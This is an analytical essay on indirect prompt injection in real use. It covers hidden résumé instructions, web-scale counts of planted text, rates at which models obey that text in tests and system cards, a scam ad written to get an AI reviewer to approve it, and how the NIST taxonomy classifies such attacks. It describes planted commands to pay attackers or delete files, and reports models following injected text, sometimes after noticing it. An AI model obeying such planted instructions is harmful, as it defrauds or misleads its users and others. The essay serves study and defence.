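Many employers use models to sort job applications, and some applicants include text meant for the model. The Star (2025) described a recruiter who found a line addressed to a chatbot while changing a résumé's formatting. Some recruiters now automatically reject applicants who do this.

In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026), Zhang, Jiang and colleagues searched 196,682 real résumés from hireEZ, a recruitment software company, for text hidden from human readers. They found it in 2,030, or about 1%. In the larger of the study's two collections, the share stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% from 2019 to 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024, and fell to 0.67% in late 2025. The researchers suspect that applicants became more cautious as employers learnt to look for hidden text.

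More than 90% of these résumés contained no instruction. The hidden text was usually a list of skills or extra work experience, which might help an applicant pass an older screening program that searched for keywords. Applicants were already doing this in 2019, before most employers used language models. Based on the published shares, only about 140 résumés, or 7 in every 10,000, contained an instruction. The rest of the hidden text was meant to deceive a screening program, but it was not an injection in the narrow sense.

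Other estimates are much higher. According to Fortune (2025), 41% of American job seekers in a survey by the hiring platform Greenhouse admitted using hidden text to get past AI filters. The Independent reports that Greenhouse found résumé tricks in about 1% of applications, while the staffing company ManpowerGroup found hidden text in roughly 10% of the résumés it scanned with a new AI system. The difference may be partly because the survey counts anyone who used hidden text even once, whereas the other two figures count individual applications or résumés.

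In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked two models to rank ten invented candidates for an IT support job. When all ten were equally qualified, adding an instruction to one résumé moved it up by an average of 4.1 places with DeepSeek-V3.2 and 2.4 places with the older GPT-4o-mini. A candidate who rises four places this way pushes four honest candidates down one place each.

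In a second group of ten candidates, half had ten years of experience and half had five. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the instruction raised a less experienced candidate by 6.5 places on average. Only four other candidates had five years of experience, so a rise that large means overtaking people with twice as much.

The benefit disappeared as more candidates added the text. With DeepSeek-V3.2, it fell close to zero once about eight of ten equally qualified candidates had done so. An applicant who hears that everyone else is adding the text may still feel forced to do the same to avoid falling behind.

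The résumés were invented, with one measure of quality, and no human looked at the rankings. Duke University's *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* explains that the hireEZ study deliberately did not test whether hidden text changed who got hired. So nobody has shown how many real candidates gained or lost an interview because of hidden text.

### Persuasion, optimisation, false claims and honest mistakes

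The timber merchant is free to write that its oak is the best in the county. If Ruth's assistant tells her that the merchant makes this claim, she can judge it as she would any other advertisement. This is ordinary persuasion. It becomes manipulation when the merchant instructs the assistant to present the claim as the assistant's own conclusion.

Besides the instruction, Baxi and colleagues tested a plain statement that the candidate was exceptionally well qualified. It hardly affected GPT-4o-mini, but it moved a résumé up 4.2 places with DeepSeek-V3.2, as much as the instruction did. They call both sentences prompt injection, but the statement is harder to classify. Applicants have always praised themselves, and a recruiter would read the same statement in a cover letter without alarm. If the statement is visible, it is better described as persuasion that a weak screening model gives too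 much weight. An applicant who hides it from the recruiter is being deceptive, even though the statement contains no instruction.

Search optimisation changes how a page is written or organised so that software ranks it higher. A supplier who puts prices in a clear table may do better with Ruth's assistant, and Ruth benefits too. Peer review is a more difficult case. *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (2026) tested reworded abstracts on 100 papers, and the rewording succeeded more than half the time when the AI reviewer had first suggested rejection. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) cites another experiment in which rewriting papers without changing their science raised AI review scores by an average of 0.45 points.

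*No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (2026) calls editing a paper to please a reviewer's chatbot manipulation, but accepts that each edit falls within normal academic writing. The practice is closer to optimisation, even when pleasing the chatbot is the author's only aim, because all the text is visible and none of it gives the reviewer instructions. It still makes the chatbot's judgement worse, and a rule against hidden instructions would not prevent this.

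Under the narrow definition, a false claim on a page, like the false bill for oak, is misinformation, and only an instruction to repeat the claim is an injection. Zhang, Bertran and colleagues instead count planted text as an injection if it tries to settle a question that its writer has no authority to settle, however it is worded. A buyer who invents a refund policy is injecting, because the marketplace makes the policy, while a buyer who lies about why they want a refund is spreading misinformation, because the agent has to ask the buyer for that reason. This definition suits an agent that makes decisions, since a false rule can be as damaging as an order. It works less well for a research assistant reading the open web, where often nobody has authority over the answer. It also counts as injections many attacks in the lower rows of the table that the narrow definition would treat as lies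 told to an agent.

A manipulated answer looks the same to the user as an ordinary mistake, because models also misread documents that nobody has tampered with. One check is to remove the suspect text and ask again, as Greshake and colleagues did with the article that Bing Chat misreported. They still could not tell whether the planted text alone had caused the error, because the chatbot's earlier false answers were by then part of its context and may have led it to continue giving false ones.

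Applicants can also submit hidden text by mistake. Duke University notes that some may have used a résumé template without knowing that it already contained such text. In that case, whoever wrote the template meant to influence the software, but the applicant did not. A recruiter who rejects every résumé with hidden text will therefore reject some applicants who did not know it was there.

### Effects on beliefs and decisions

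Manipulating an application matters only if its answer changes what somebody thinks or does. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, ran the most realistic test so far of covert influence through a chatbot. They recruited registered voters in three American states and gave them four weeks to get used to an assistant built for the study. They then randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks.

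One group used an assistant that had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, but only when the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The other two groups used the normal assistant. At the end, one of these two groups had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point in a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. The 95% confidence interval for the covert effect ran from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the true effect on such a vote may be zero. On a more sensitive measure that combined three questions, opinion shifted by 0.034 standard deviations, just enough to pass the researchers' one-sided test.

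The covert assistant had few chances to argue. It raised basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never encountered the subject, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. Its remarks were also short, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Lack of exposure does not explain the whole gap between the covert and open effects, because the estimated effect on people who did receive a covert argument was only 0.068 standard deviations. Timing may explain some of the gap, since the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately afterwards.

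Users also rated the covert assistant as slightly more biased than the normal one and were less willing to keep using it. A company that secretly pushed a political view on its customers might lose some of them and gain very little influence.

The experiment is good evidence against the fear that a chatbot can quietly change political opinions through passing remarks. It covered only one policy, however, and Velez and colleagues expect a smaller effect on a more divisive issue. It did not involve planted text, because the people who ran the assistant also wrote its instructions. It also did not test whether users accept false facts, notice a missing source, or follow bad advice about what to buy. The researchers suggest that an assistant drawing on biased sources could have a larger effect.

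Ruth's question about the three timber merchants differs from the experiment in ways that favour the attacker. She raised the subject herself, so the assistant does not have to wait for a chance to bring it up. She probably has no firm opinion to overcome, and she means to act on the answer that morning. Neither the 1 point nor the 21 points can be applied to her case, and nobody has yet run a similar experiment on this kind of advice.

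When the application makes the decision, the attacker does not have to change anyone's beliefs. A marketplace agent that accepts an invented policy pays the refund even if the policy would not have convinced a person. A recruiter who interviews the top three candidates on a ranked list may never open the fourth résumé, and the candidate who dropped to fourth place will probably receive only a generic rejection.

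## How often attacks are found, obeyed and harmful

A security company that reports "thousands of attacks" may have counted planted instructions it found, instructions that applications obeyed, harmful actions that applications completed, or losses that people suffered. An instruction planted in an email to Ruth counts as found once a filter spots it. It counts as obeyed if her AI assistant follows it and puts a false payment in her approval queue. The harmful action is complete only if the payment goes out, and the firm suffers a loss only if nobody can get the money back.

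Most published figures concern instructions that researchers found on web pages or that models obeyed in tests.

### How a low rate can produce many successes

A model's compliance rate is the share of trials in which it follows a planted instruction. Even a very low rate can produce many successes, because a great many applications can read the same web page. The figures in this table are invented and describe one page with a planted instruction for AI agents to pay a $40 fee.

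| Quantity | Invented figure | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Planted instructions found | 1 | Researchers find the page |
| Instructions obeyed | 1,000 | Agents read the page 200,000 times and obey 0.5% of the time |
| Harmful actions completed | 100 | One in ten of the agents that obey can pay without approval |
| Losses suffered | 25 payments, or $1,000 | Owners recover the other 75 payments |

A journalist could truthfully describe this as one attack, 1,000 hijacked agents or $1,000 in losses, and the model's developer could advertise that the model resisted 99.5% of the time. If Ruth's assistant reads the page once, it has a 1 in 200 chance of obeying. The attacker spent almost nothing on the page and may be happy with 25 payments. An attacker who plants 10,000 instructions on pages that no AI application reads gets nothing.

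The multiplication is reliable only as an average over many pages. The agents that read any one page probably run on a few popular models, so many of them will obey or refuse together. The number for a single page could therefore be close to zero or far above 1,000.

### A search of 1.2 billion web addresses

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues, April 2026) gives the most detailed public count. It searched 1.2 billion URLs from the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, along with material from Censys and Shodan, two services that scan machines connected to the internet.

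An automated search for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection found 31,206 matches. Two reviewers checked these, grouping similar ones, and confirmed 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages. The rest were harmless uses of the same phrases, for example in tutorials and news articles about prompt injection.

Only the Common Crawl pages can support an estimate of how common injections are, because the researchers took from Censys and Shodan only material that already matched their phrases. In Common Crawl they confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, which gives

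9,676 ÷ 1,200,000,000 ≈ 0.000008

or about 8 pages per million URLs. The pages belonged to just 285 of 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website), so an affected site had 34 such pages on average. An assistant that opened pages at random would hardly ever meet one. But Ruth's assistant doesn't open pages at random, and the rate varied with the kind of site. It was lowest among the 10,000 most popular sites, although job listings and shopping sites had raised rates even there.

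The reviewers also labelled each injection by its apparent objective.

| Objective | Injections | Share of all 15,387 | What the text typically asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disruption | 8,894 | 58% | Useless output, such as random numbers |
| Data protection | 4,093 | 27% | No copying of the page or training on it |
| Bot identification | 3,096 | 20% | A reply or action that reveals an AI reader |
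| Unclear | 2,632 | 17% | A different task with no evident purpose |
| Reputation manipulation | 1,521 | 10% | Promotion, citations or favourable reviews |
| Data theft | 13 | Under 0.1% | A system prompt or other secrets |

One prompt can have several labels, so the counts add up to 20,249.

Most of these prompts fall outside the three categories of abuse. Disruption is closest to NIST's availability violation, and data theft belongs under privacy. Reputation manipulation fits fairly well into NIST's manipulation category. The study has no category for fraud, so a page demanding payment would be counted under another heading, if the search found it. The study has no category for malware either, although the disruption count includes 157 prompts containing commands, some of them destructive.

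Website owners planted 81% of the injections in Common Crawl. Another 18% appeared in material that a site published for someone else, such as job advertisements, and 2% in comments and other user contributions. Many owners were trying to keep AI systems away from their own work, so their injections may not count as attacks.

These injections also last a long time. Khodayari and colleagues checked older copies of the affected pages and found that, among pages with a copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection at that time. Even a weak instruction reaches more readers the longer its page stays up, as in the invented example.

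### Testing the planted text on 13 models

Khodayari and colleagues tested whether models would obey 100 different injections, each on the page where they had found it. They gave every page to 13 models in four formats, asked for a summary, and checked all 5,200 results by hand. The models followed the planted text in 81 trials, or 1.6%.

The models obeyed injections more often when the researchers reduced a page to plain text. They did so in 3.9% of trials on average, and the three smallest models did so in 8%. In the three formats that kept some of the page's structure, the average was between 0.2% and 1.1%. This is probably because 87% of the injections in the whole collection were invisible to human readers, and a page's structure contains clues that text was hidden. Plain text lacks those clues, so the injection looks like any other sentence.

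Two of the low compliance rates are understated because two of the structured formats made pages too long for some models to process. The models failed to produce a usable answer in 20% of trials with one format and 26% with the other. Excluding those failures raises the compliance rates from 1.1% to about 1.4% and from 0.2% to about 0.3%, so the failures explain only a small part of the gap. In six trials, a model pointed out the planted instruction but still followed it.

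The models were only asked to summarise and could not spend money or delete files, so the test measured how often they obeyed attacks but not the harm this could cause. Only two, GPT-5.4 and a small ByteDance model, were closed commercial models, and they obeyed in 5 of 800 trials. Both are some way behind the leading models of late 2026.

The search by known phrases is a more serious limit. It misses text in images, most languages other than English, pages behind a login, and sites that show the instruction only to AI agents. It also misses attacks with no known phrase, such as the invented refund policy in the task-tampering benchmark. The researchers found that 99% of the injections openly told the model to drop its task, but they had searched largely for phrases of that kind. They call their count a lower bound. Their compliance rates may also be too low, because the search favors familiar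 attacks, which models resist best.

### Google's and Unit 42's figures

*AI threats in the wild*, which Google published in April 2026, describes a similar search of Common Crawl. Google looked for known phrases, had its Gemini model judge the purpose of each match, and gave the results to human reviewers. Many of the injections were pranks. Others guided AI summaries, promoted a business or tried to keep AI agents off the site. Google labelled a separate group malicious, meaning that they tried to steal or destroy data.

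This malicious group grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google published the percentage without the counts, so the group could have grown from 25 pages to 33 or from 25,000 to 33,000. It also gave no figures for the months between. Since one website can hold dozens of affected pages, the rise could reflect a general trend or a few site owners adding many pages. The group excludes promotion, and Google lists no fraud in it, so the 32% rise is weak evidence about abuse violations.

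Google judged most of what it found to be unsophisticated work by individual site authors. It thought one malicious example, a command to delete every file on the reader's computer, was unlikely to succeed. Common Crawl contains little social media, which Google plans to study separately.

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, instead used telemetry, the data that the company's security systems collect while running. In its March 2026 report, 28.6% of the injections were meant to produce irrelevant output, 14.2% to destroy data, and 9.5% to get harmful content past an AI moderator. Another 6.2% were meant to trigger unauthorised transactions, such as a payment of $5,000 to an account the attacker controlled. Of the figures in the three reports, this 6.2% comes closest to measuring fraud, but Unit 42 did not publish a total, so it could represent half a dozen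 pages or hundreds.

Unit 42 also rated severity by the attacker's intent, so an instruction to delete a database counts as critical even if no application that reads it has a database to delete. This is a sensible way to decide which pages to block first, but a reader could easily mistake a rise in "critical" injections for a rise in serious damage.

Adding these reports together would not give a reliable worldwide total, because some pages would be counted twice. Khodayari and colleagues searched Common Crawl, as did Google. Unit 42's data overlaps too. Its examples and those of Khodayari and colleagues both include a joke request for the word "cabbage" five million times.

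The reports also cover different populations. Commands to destroy data make up 14.2% of Unit 42's injections, while all 157 command prompts make up about 1% of the 15,387. The gap may come from where each team looked, how it defined its categories, or both. Email security companies count messages instead of pages, and one campaign can send thousands of copies of the same text. A combined total would depend mostly on which companies published.

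### Signs of ready-made tools

Several findings suggest that some people now produce injections with tools instead of writing each one by hand. Google found a long promotional prompt that seemed to come from an automated search-optimisation program. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, researchers at the security company Forcepoint saw the same templates on several websites and took this as a sign of "organized tooling". Unit 42 found a scam advertisement for military glasses with 24 attempts to make an AI reviewer approve it, each labelled by method in the page's code.

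The scam advertisement is the strongest of these examples because its author had a criminal purpose and worked systematically. Shared templates are weaker evidence. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections in their data, but saw no sign of coordination. The most common template was a request for random numbers, and people can pass on a joke or a defensive notice without a criminal organisation being involved.

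Google also found no significant use of the advanced data-theft methods that security researchers published in 2025. It expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated as AI agents become more valuable targets and attackers automate their work. None of these reports identifies a criminal group that sells injection tools.

### How often leading models obey

AI companies publish compliance rates in system cards, the documents that describe a model's tests before release. The attacks in these tests are generally stronger than the text on ordinary web pages, because the testers want to know what a determined attacker could do. Two VentureBeat articles reported the figures for Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released in February and May 2026. The Decoder reported those for the later Opus 5, and *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reported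 OpenAI's October figure. "Safeguards" are extra protections the company adds around the model.

| Model | Test | Attacks that succeeded | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, 200 attempts, no safeguards | 0% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, 1 attempt, no safeguards | 17.8% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, 200 attempts, no safeguards | 78.6% | VentureBeat |
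| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, 200 attempts, safeguards | 57.1% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browser, per attempt, no safeguards | 31.5% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browser, per attempt, safeguards | 0.5% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser, 129 scenarios | 0% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | General test by the security company Gray Swan, 15 attempts | 2.0% | The Decoder |
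| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's test of indirect injection | 2.87% | Cross |

Models quickly got better at resisting attacks during 2026. On the Gray Swan test, the attack success rate fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test it covers. These figures do not cover the newest models. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out on 17 November, and Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 by then.

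The results for Opus 4.6 show why a single rate for a model means little. No attack succeeded while the model was writing code, but 17.8% of first attempts succeeded when it operated a graphical interface. Repeating an attack made success more likely, but about a fifth of attacks still failed after 200 attempts. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, almost all would have succeeded by then, so some situations must be much harder to attack than others.

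An agent that scores zero may still fail sometimes. If the 129 browser scenarios were a random sample of the situations agents face, an agent with a true failure rate of 2.3% would still have about a one in twenty chance of recording no failures. Real attackers also choose the situations that suit them, so the failure rate they cause could be higher.

Companies sometimes publish a rate for direct injection alongside the indirect one. According to Cross, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Sol had 99.99% resistance to direct injection and 97.13% to indirect. The failure rate for indirect injection was therefore 2.87%, nearly 300 times the 0.01% rate for direct injection. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes a similar pattern in the earlier GPT-5.6. The indirect figure is the relevant one for Ruth's assistant.

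Readers can't rank Anthropic and OpenAI from the table because each company chose its own attacks and settings. VentureBeat noted that OpenAI's April card for GPT-5.5 covered only one route into the model and used only known attacks. A shared benchmark avoids this problem. Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Total* lists May results for five models that are now old. The attacks succeeded 10.7% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6, 27.2% against GPT-5.3-Codex and 29.6% against Gemini 3.1 Pro. Differences of that size matter because many products run on older or cheaper models than the ones their makers advertise.

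Benchmarks also become less useful as models improve. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (July 2026) reports that the company's latest models had already saturated the commonly used tests, scoring too well for the tests to reveal further progress or remaining weaknesses. Harder tests can still expose failures. *FrontierBreach*, from the security company PromptArmor, builds its attacks around long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

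### Confirmed losses

Nobody has published a reliable total for the money or data that people have lost through planted instructions. The web searches counted planted text and the model tests used no real victims, so neither measured losses. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of an attack like the one in the military glasses advertisement succeeding against an AI reviewer in actual use.

Zscaler and Sublime Security also did not confirm any losses from the fraud campaigns they found, and Darktrace reported only a handful of victims of any kind by May. The altered release of Cline is the best-documented case of harm outside a test, although the evidence linking it to a planted instruction is circumstantial.

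Some losses have surely gone unrecorded. A company that discovers a false payment may report it to its bank as ordinary invoice fraud without asking whether an AI assistant handled the email. The company may be unable to find out unless the assistant kept a record of what it read before it acted. Companies are also reluctant to disclose that their own software contributed to a fraud.

Still, the shortage of confirmed cases is evidence against heavy losses from fraud and malware. If planted instructions had been causing such losses throughout 2026, somebody would probably have published a well-documented example. Many security companies are looking for victims, and any of them would gain publicity and customers by documenting a large theft. People also tend to notice stolen money, at least when more than a few dollars is missing.

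The same reasoning hardly applies to manipulation. If Ruth's assistant steers her to the second-best timber merchant, she still buys real oak from a legitimate supplier, so no bank, antivirus program or police report will record that she could have had a better offer.

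## Mixed cases, and whether abuse is a separate class

Fraud, malware and manipulation differ in several ways, including how soon a victim finds out. The table describes the usual form of each.

| Category | What the attacker repurposes | Who or what the attacker deceives | Who suffers the harm | How soon it shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | The user's trust in the application, or its permission to pay, order or forward | The user, the application or both | The user or the user's employer, unless someone recovers the money | Often within weeks, on a statement or when the real supplier asks for payment |
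| Malware | The ability to recommend links, install software or send messages | The user who follows a link, or the application that installs or forwards something | The owner of the infected machine, then customers and contacts | Often late, after the malware has already stolen something |
| Manipulation | The ability to summarise, compare and judge | The user who relies on the answer, or the application if it makes the decision | The user, or an outsider such as a better job applicant | Possibly never |

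Real attacks do not always keep to one row.

### A scam advertisement written for an AI reviewer

An advertising platform can use a model to check advertisements before the public sees them. In December 2025, Unit 42 reported a web page that seemed to target such a model. The page advertised "military glasses" with a fake discount and made-up comments, and a button led to a separate site that sold them. It also contained instructions for an AI reviewer to approve it. Unit 42 knew of no earlier report of a real attempt of this kind.

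A reviewer that obeyed would give a false judgement in the scammer's interest, which is manipulation. But the scammer gains nothing from that judgement unless somebody then buys the glasses, so the case also involves fraud. In the first half of the table, the case matches the manipulation row, because the scammer repurposes a system's ability to judge and deceives the system. The second half matches the fraud row, because shoppers lose the money and discover the fraud when the glasses disappoint them or never arrive.

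It makes sense to treat this as two offences. The discount and the comments deceive the shopper, which doesn't require an AI system. If the scammer had bribed a human reviewer, the shopper would lose the same money in the same way. The attack on the application is manipulation, and it lets an ordinary fraud through. Bing Chat's gift card offer was different because the chatbot itself deceived the user.

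Classifying the scam advertisement only as manipulation would hide how serious it is. Unit 42 gives medium severity to planted text that makes recruitment software favour a candidate, or makes an AI system write only good reviews of a business. It gives high severity to the scam advertisement because people could lose money directly. In all three cases, an interested party dictates the model's verdict. An engineer fixing the model can treat them alike, but a platform deciding which to deal with first needs to know the likely consequences of each.

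### A stolen password

Suppose an attacker plants text that makes Ruth's assistant send her to a fake copy of her bank's sign-in page, where she types her password. This is fraud, because the attacker deceived her through the application to obtain her credentials. It is also a privacy compromise, because the attacker has gained restricted information.

NIST's taxonomy has not settled where such a case belongs. The 2024 edition put false sign-in pages under abuse and information coaxed out in conversation under privacy. In 2025, Vassilev and colleagues moved the sign-in pages to integrity and left the conversations under privacy. In both editions, the class of the theft depends on whether Ruth types the password into a web page or the chat window, although the thief gets the same password either way.

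The 2025 edition acknowledges some overlap. It describes an attack that makes a model obtain information from a user and then leak it, and calls this "a blend of integrity and privacy attacks". The two parts can also happen separately. If Ruth refuses to answer, the assistant has worked against her but leaked nothing. Or the assistant might find a password in an old email and forward it without asking her anything.

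Both labels are useful to Ruth because they call for different responses. A stolen password causes no loss until someone uses it, and the privacy label is a reminder to change it before then. The fraud label is a reminder to warn the bank and look for payments she did not make. If the thief had taken her client list instead, she could not change it, and the bank could not help.

### Text that tells scrapers to stop

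About a quarter of the planted instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found told AI systems not to copy a page or train on it. Unit 42 opens its report on planted instructions with a related notice. The page is full of real malicious prompts, so Unit 42 recommends against giving it to an agent, and asks any agent that reads it anyway to treat the examples as educational and not follow the commands in them.

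Few people would call a notice that says "do not copy this page" an attack, but the 2024 definition of abuse, read literally, could make the site owner who wrote it an attacker. The owner is an outsider to whoever runs the scraper, has their own objective, and uses planted text to redirect the scraper from its intended use.

A job applicant who plants an instruction in a résumé may sincerely believe that AI screening is unfair, but the instruction still misleads the recruiter, so a good motive is not enough to rule out abuse.

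Authority is a better test, and Zhang, Bertran and colleagues use it to decide what counts as an injection. A site owner has some say over how others copy the site, to an extent that depends on copyright law and any contract, but no say over what Ruth's assistant tells her about a competitor.

Another useful test is whether the text would still work if the application correctly identified who wrote it. An agent that identified the page's publisher as the source of a notice would still have good reason to take it seriously, whereas planted text that poses as the user's order works only if the agent misidentifies its source. Websites have long used a file called robots.txt to tell automated visitors which pages to leave alone. That request is open, and whoever runs the visiting program can decide whether to respect it. A plain notice in the page is the same sort of request in a less suitable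 place.

Some defensive text fails these tests. An owner who makes a scraper produce random numbers is damaging somebody else's work, not just refusing permission. Unit 42 makes a similar distinction. It rates benign text against scraping as low severity, and rates making an assistant refuse to process a page, for instance by deliberately setting off its safety filters, as medium. The same person may do both for the same reason, but setting off a safety filter tricks the application instead of asking it not to use the page.

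It also matters who is reading the page. Ruth's assistant might visit a timber merchant's page once to check a price for her, then leave because of a notice meant for companies that copy entire sites. Ruth wouldn't get the price, and the merchant might lose a sale.

Vassilev and colleagues faced a similar problem in 2024 with tools that artists use to spoil their images as training data. They wrote that the tools were created "with noble intentions" but become harmful when malicious people use them. The same is true of text that stops an AI system from reading a page. A newspaper could use it to protect its articles, and a fraudulent shop could use it to keep a customer's assistant from checking the shop.

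None of this fits a row of the table, because the owner takes no money, spreads no software and obtains no false judgement. A defensive prompt that counts as an attack is closest to an availability violation, because it is meant to stop a system from working on a page.

### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance. Five days later the company published its own account, which the Straits Times summarises in *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026).

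The attack began in June, when a member of Binance's wallet development team downloaded a tool that hackers had altered. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the credentials, but the attackers had already learnt who worked on the wallets. In September, another engineer, who was looking for a new job, interviewed with a fake company and then downloaded malicious code. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes the download as a coding test.

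On 20 October, the attackers used that engineer's computer and an internal AI tool to take control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later, they used one developer's computer and credentials stolen from the other to run a script against the service that signs wallet transactions. In the first four minutes, they removed 233.46 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP from five wallets. The last unauthorised transfer came nearly four hours after the first. Binance and others had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion by 3 November. The exchange is repaying its customers. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denied it.

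*It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were "Vibe Coding"* (Landymore, 2026) puts AI at the start of the story as well. "Vibe coding" means getting an AI system to write software from plain requests. The employee in June wanted an AI coding tool and clicked a malicious advertisement. The headline overstates AI's role, because Binance detected the resulting infection and the attackers needed the fake interview in September to get back in.

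The AI tool's part on 20 October is harder to classify. Landymore calls the tool hijacked, but The Straits Times does not explain how the attackers used it and does not mention planted instructions. The attackers may have typed requests into it from the engineer's computer while posing as the engineer, which would be impersonation, like a thief using Ruth's password to instruct her assistant. They may have altered the tool's software, which would be ordinary tampering. Or they may have planted instructions where the wallet developers' own AI tool would read them. Only this last possibility would be an abuse violation, so these accounts do not justify counting the theft as one.

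The theft does show how valuable a company's own AI tools can be to someone who has already broken in. According to a cybersecurity expert in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, those tools became part of the attack.

### Whether intrusion should have been a fourth category

Greshake and colleagues listed intrusion as a separate threat, but NIST gave it no heading. The nine days between the takeover and the theft are a good argument for giving it one. Suppose a Binance analyst had discovered on 25 October that outsiders controlled two wallet developers' systems. It would have been the company's most important discovery that year, but the analyst could not have called it a completed fraud, because the money was still there, or manipulation, because nobody had manipulated an answer. "Malware" would describe the code on the job-seeking engineer's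 computer but not the attackers' control of the systems.

The intrusion and the theft also call for different responses. Cabral (2026), in *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used in $6.3bn*, reports that Binance rebuilt systems and withdrew credentials linked to the affected engineers. Those measures would have been just as necessary if the thieves had taken nothing, whereas repaying customers addresses the theft.

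The argument against a separate category for intrusion is that fraud, malware and manipulation describe what an attacker does with an application, while intrusion is a step towards doing it. The thieves who spent five months on Binance, for example, wanted more than access to its systems. Every abuse violation also involves some unauthorised control of an application, so a category for control would include nearly everything in the other three.

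Intrusion therefore needs a name, but it would make a poor fourth category. An analyst should be able to record that an outsider has control and add any harm later.

### NIST's revision of March 2025

In the 2025 edition, Vassilev and colleagues replaced abuse with a fourth goal called misuse enablement, which means deliberately bypassing the technical restrictions that a system's owner has placed on its use, such as a system prompt or safety training. They tied indirect prompt injection to "at least three" goals (availability, integrity and privacy), whereas the 2024 edition had tied it to four. They moved most of the old abuse entries to integrity.

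| Entry under abuse in 2024 | Place in the 2025 edition |
|---|---|
| Promoting hate speech, or creating violent media or malicious code | Misuse enablement, if the attacker gets round a restriction |
| Phishing and masquerading | Integrity, as fraudulent recommendations and false sign-in pages |
| Spreading malware | Integrity, as links to sites with harmful downloads |
| Spreading injections | Integrity, as self-propagating injections |
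| Wrong summaries, hidden sources and historical distortion | Integrity |
| Answers slanted to suit a described person | No entry of its own |

The revision separates the two meanings that "abuse" had in 2024. Jailbreaking a chatbot now falls under misuse enablement, and planting text as an outsider falls mostly under integrity. The word "abuse" remains in the 2025 edition as a keyword, although it was not a keyword in 2024.

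Misuse enablement is narrower than the broad meaning of abuse because it covers only misuse that involves getting around a model's restrictions. Someone who has an unrestricted model write a scam email has misused it without getting around any. Vassilev and colleagues explain that attackers often use the same methods across models and kinds of misuse, so the taxonomy can classify the methods without listing every harmful use. This explains how the new category is defined, but they give no reason for dropping abuse in either their section on attackers' goals or the one on indirect injection.

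The document's index lists indirect prompt injection under three goals, but its diagram of attacks on generative AI has four labels for it, and the fourth appears to belong to misuse. The phrase "at least three" allows for a fourth goal. For example, a web page could contain a jailbreak that makes a visitor's chatbot produce output the chatbot's owner has forbidden. The attacker would bypass the owner's restrictions without using the chatbot.

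### The case for merging abuse into integrity

The 2024 edition contains good evidence for the merger. Vassilev and colleagues listed wrong summaries and disinformation both as integrity violations and as abuse. The two entries on summaries use nearly the same words and cite the same experiments by Greshake and colleagues, so there is no basis for filing a wrong summary under one category rather than the other.

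One suggested boundary would have classed attacks on the primary task as integrity violations and malicious side tasks as abuse. Under that rule, a false summary would violate integrity, while a false payment would be abuse. But manipulation mostly corrupts the primary task, so the rule would have removed it from the abuse class altogether.

The boundary between abuse and integrity violations is also hard to defend for fraud. If a clerk gave Ruth an accurate summary of her mail but also sent $2,000 of her money to a stranger, she would not say the clerk had done the job properly. Part of the job is to leave her money alone unless she asks. On this view, a hijacked system always performs its task wrongly, so every abuse violation is also an integrity violation. The 2025 wording fits this view, since its integrity attacks include making an agent do the attacker's task "instead of (or in addition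 to)" the user's.

However, the same reasoning would also make privacy and availability violations part of the integrity class, because an assistant that sends the client list to a stranger or freezes also performs its task wrongly. The taxonomy would then have few distinctions left. The privacy class is worth keeping because people need to know when information has leaked. Abuse is worth keeping as a separate class for a similar reason, since people also need to know when money has been lost.

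The 2024 scheme arguably mixed two ways of sorting attacks, because availability, integrity and privacy are properties of a system, whereas abuse describes what an attacker uses the system for. The 2025 scheme still mixes them, because misuse enablement is not a property of a system either.

### What an integrity label leaves out

The label "integrity violation" does not help a firm decide how to respond to an incident. Suppose a firm's monthly security report lists three such violations: an assistant paid a false bill, a coding agent installed malware, and a purchasing assistant recommended the wrong supplier. The firm should call its bank about the bill, disconnect the infected computer, and reconsider its choice of supplier.

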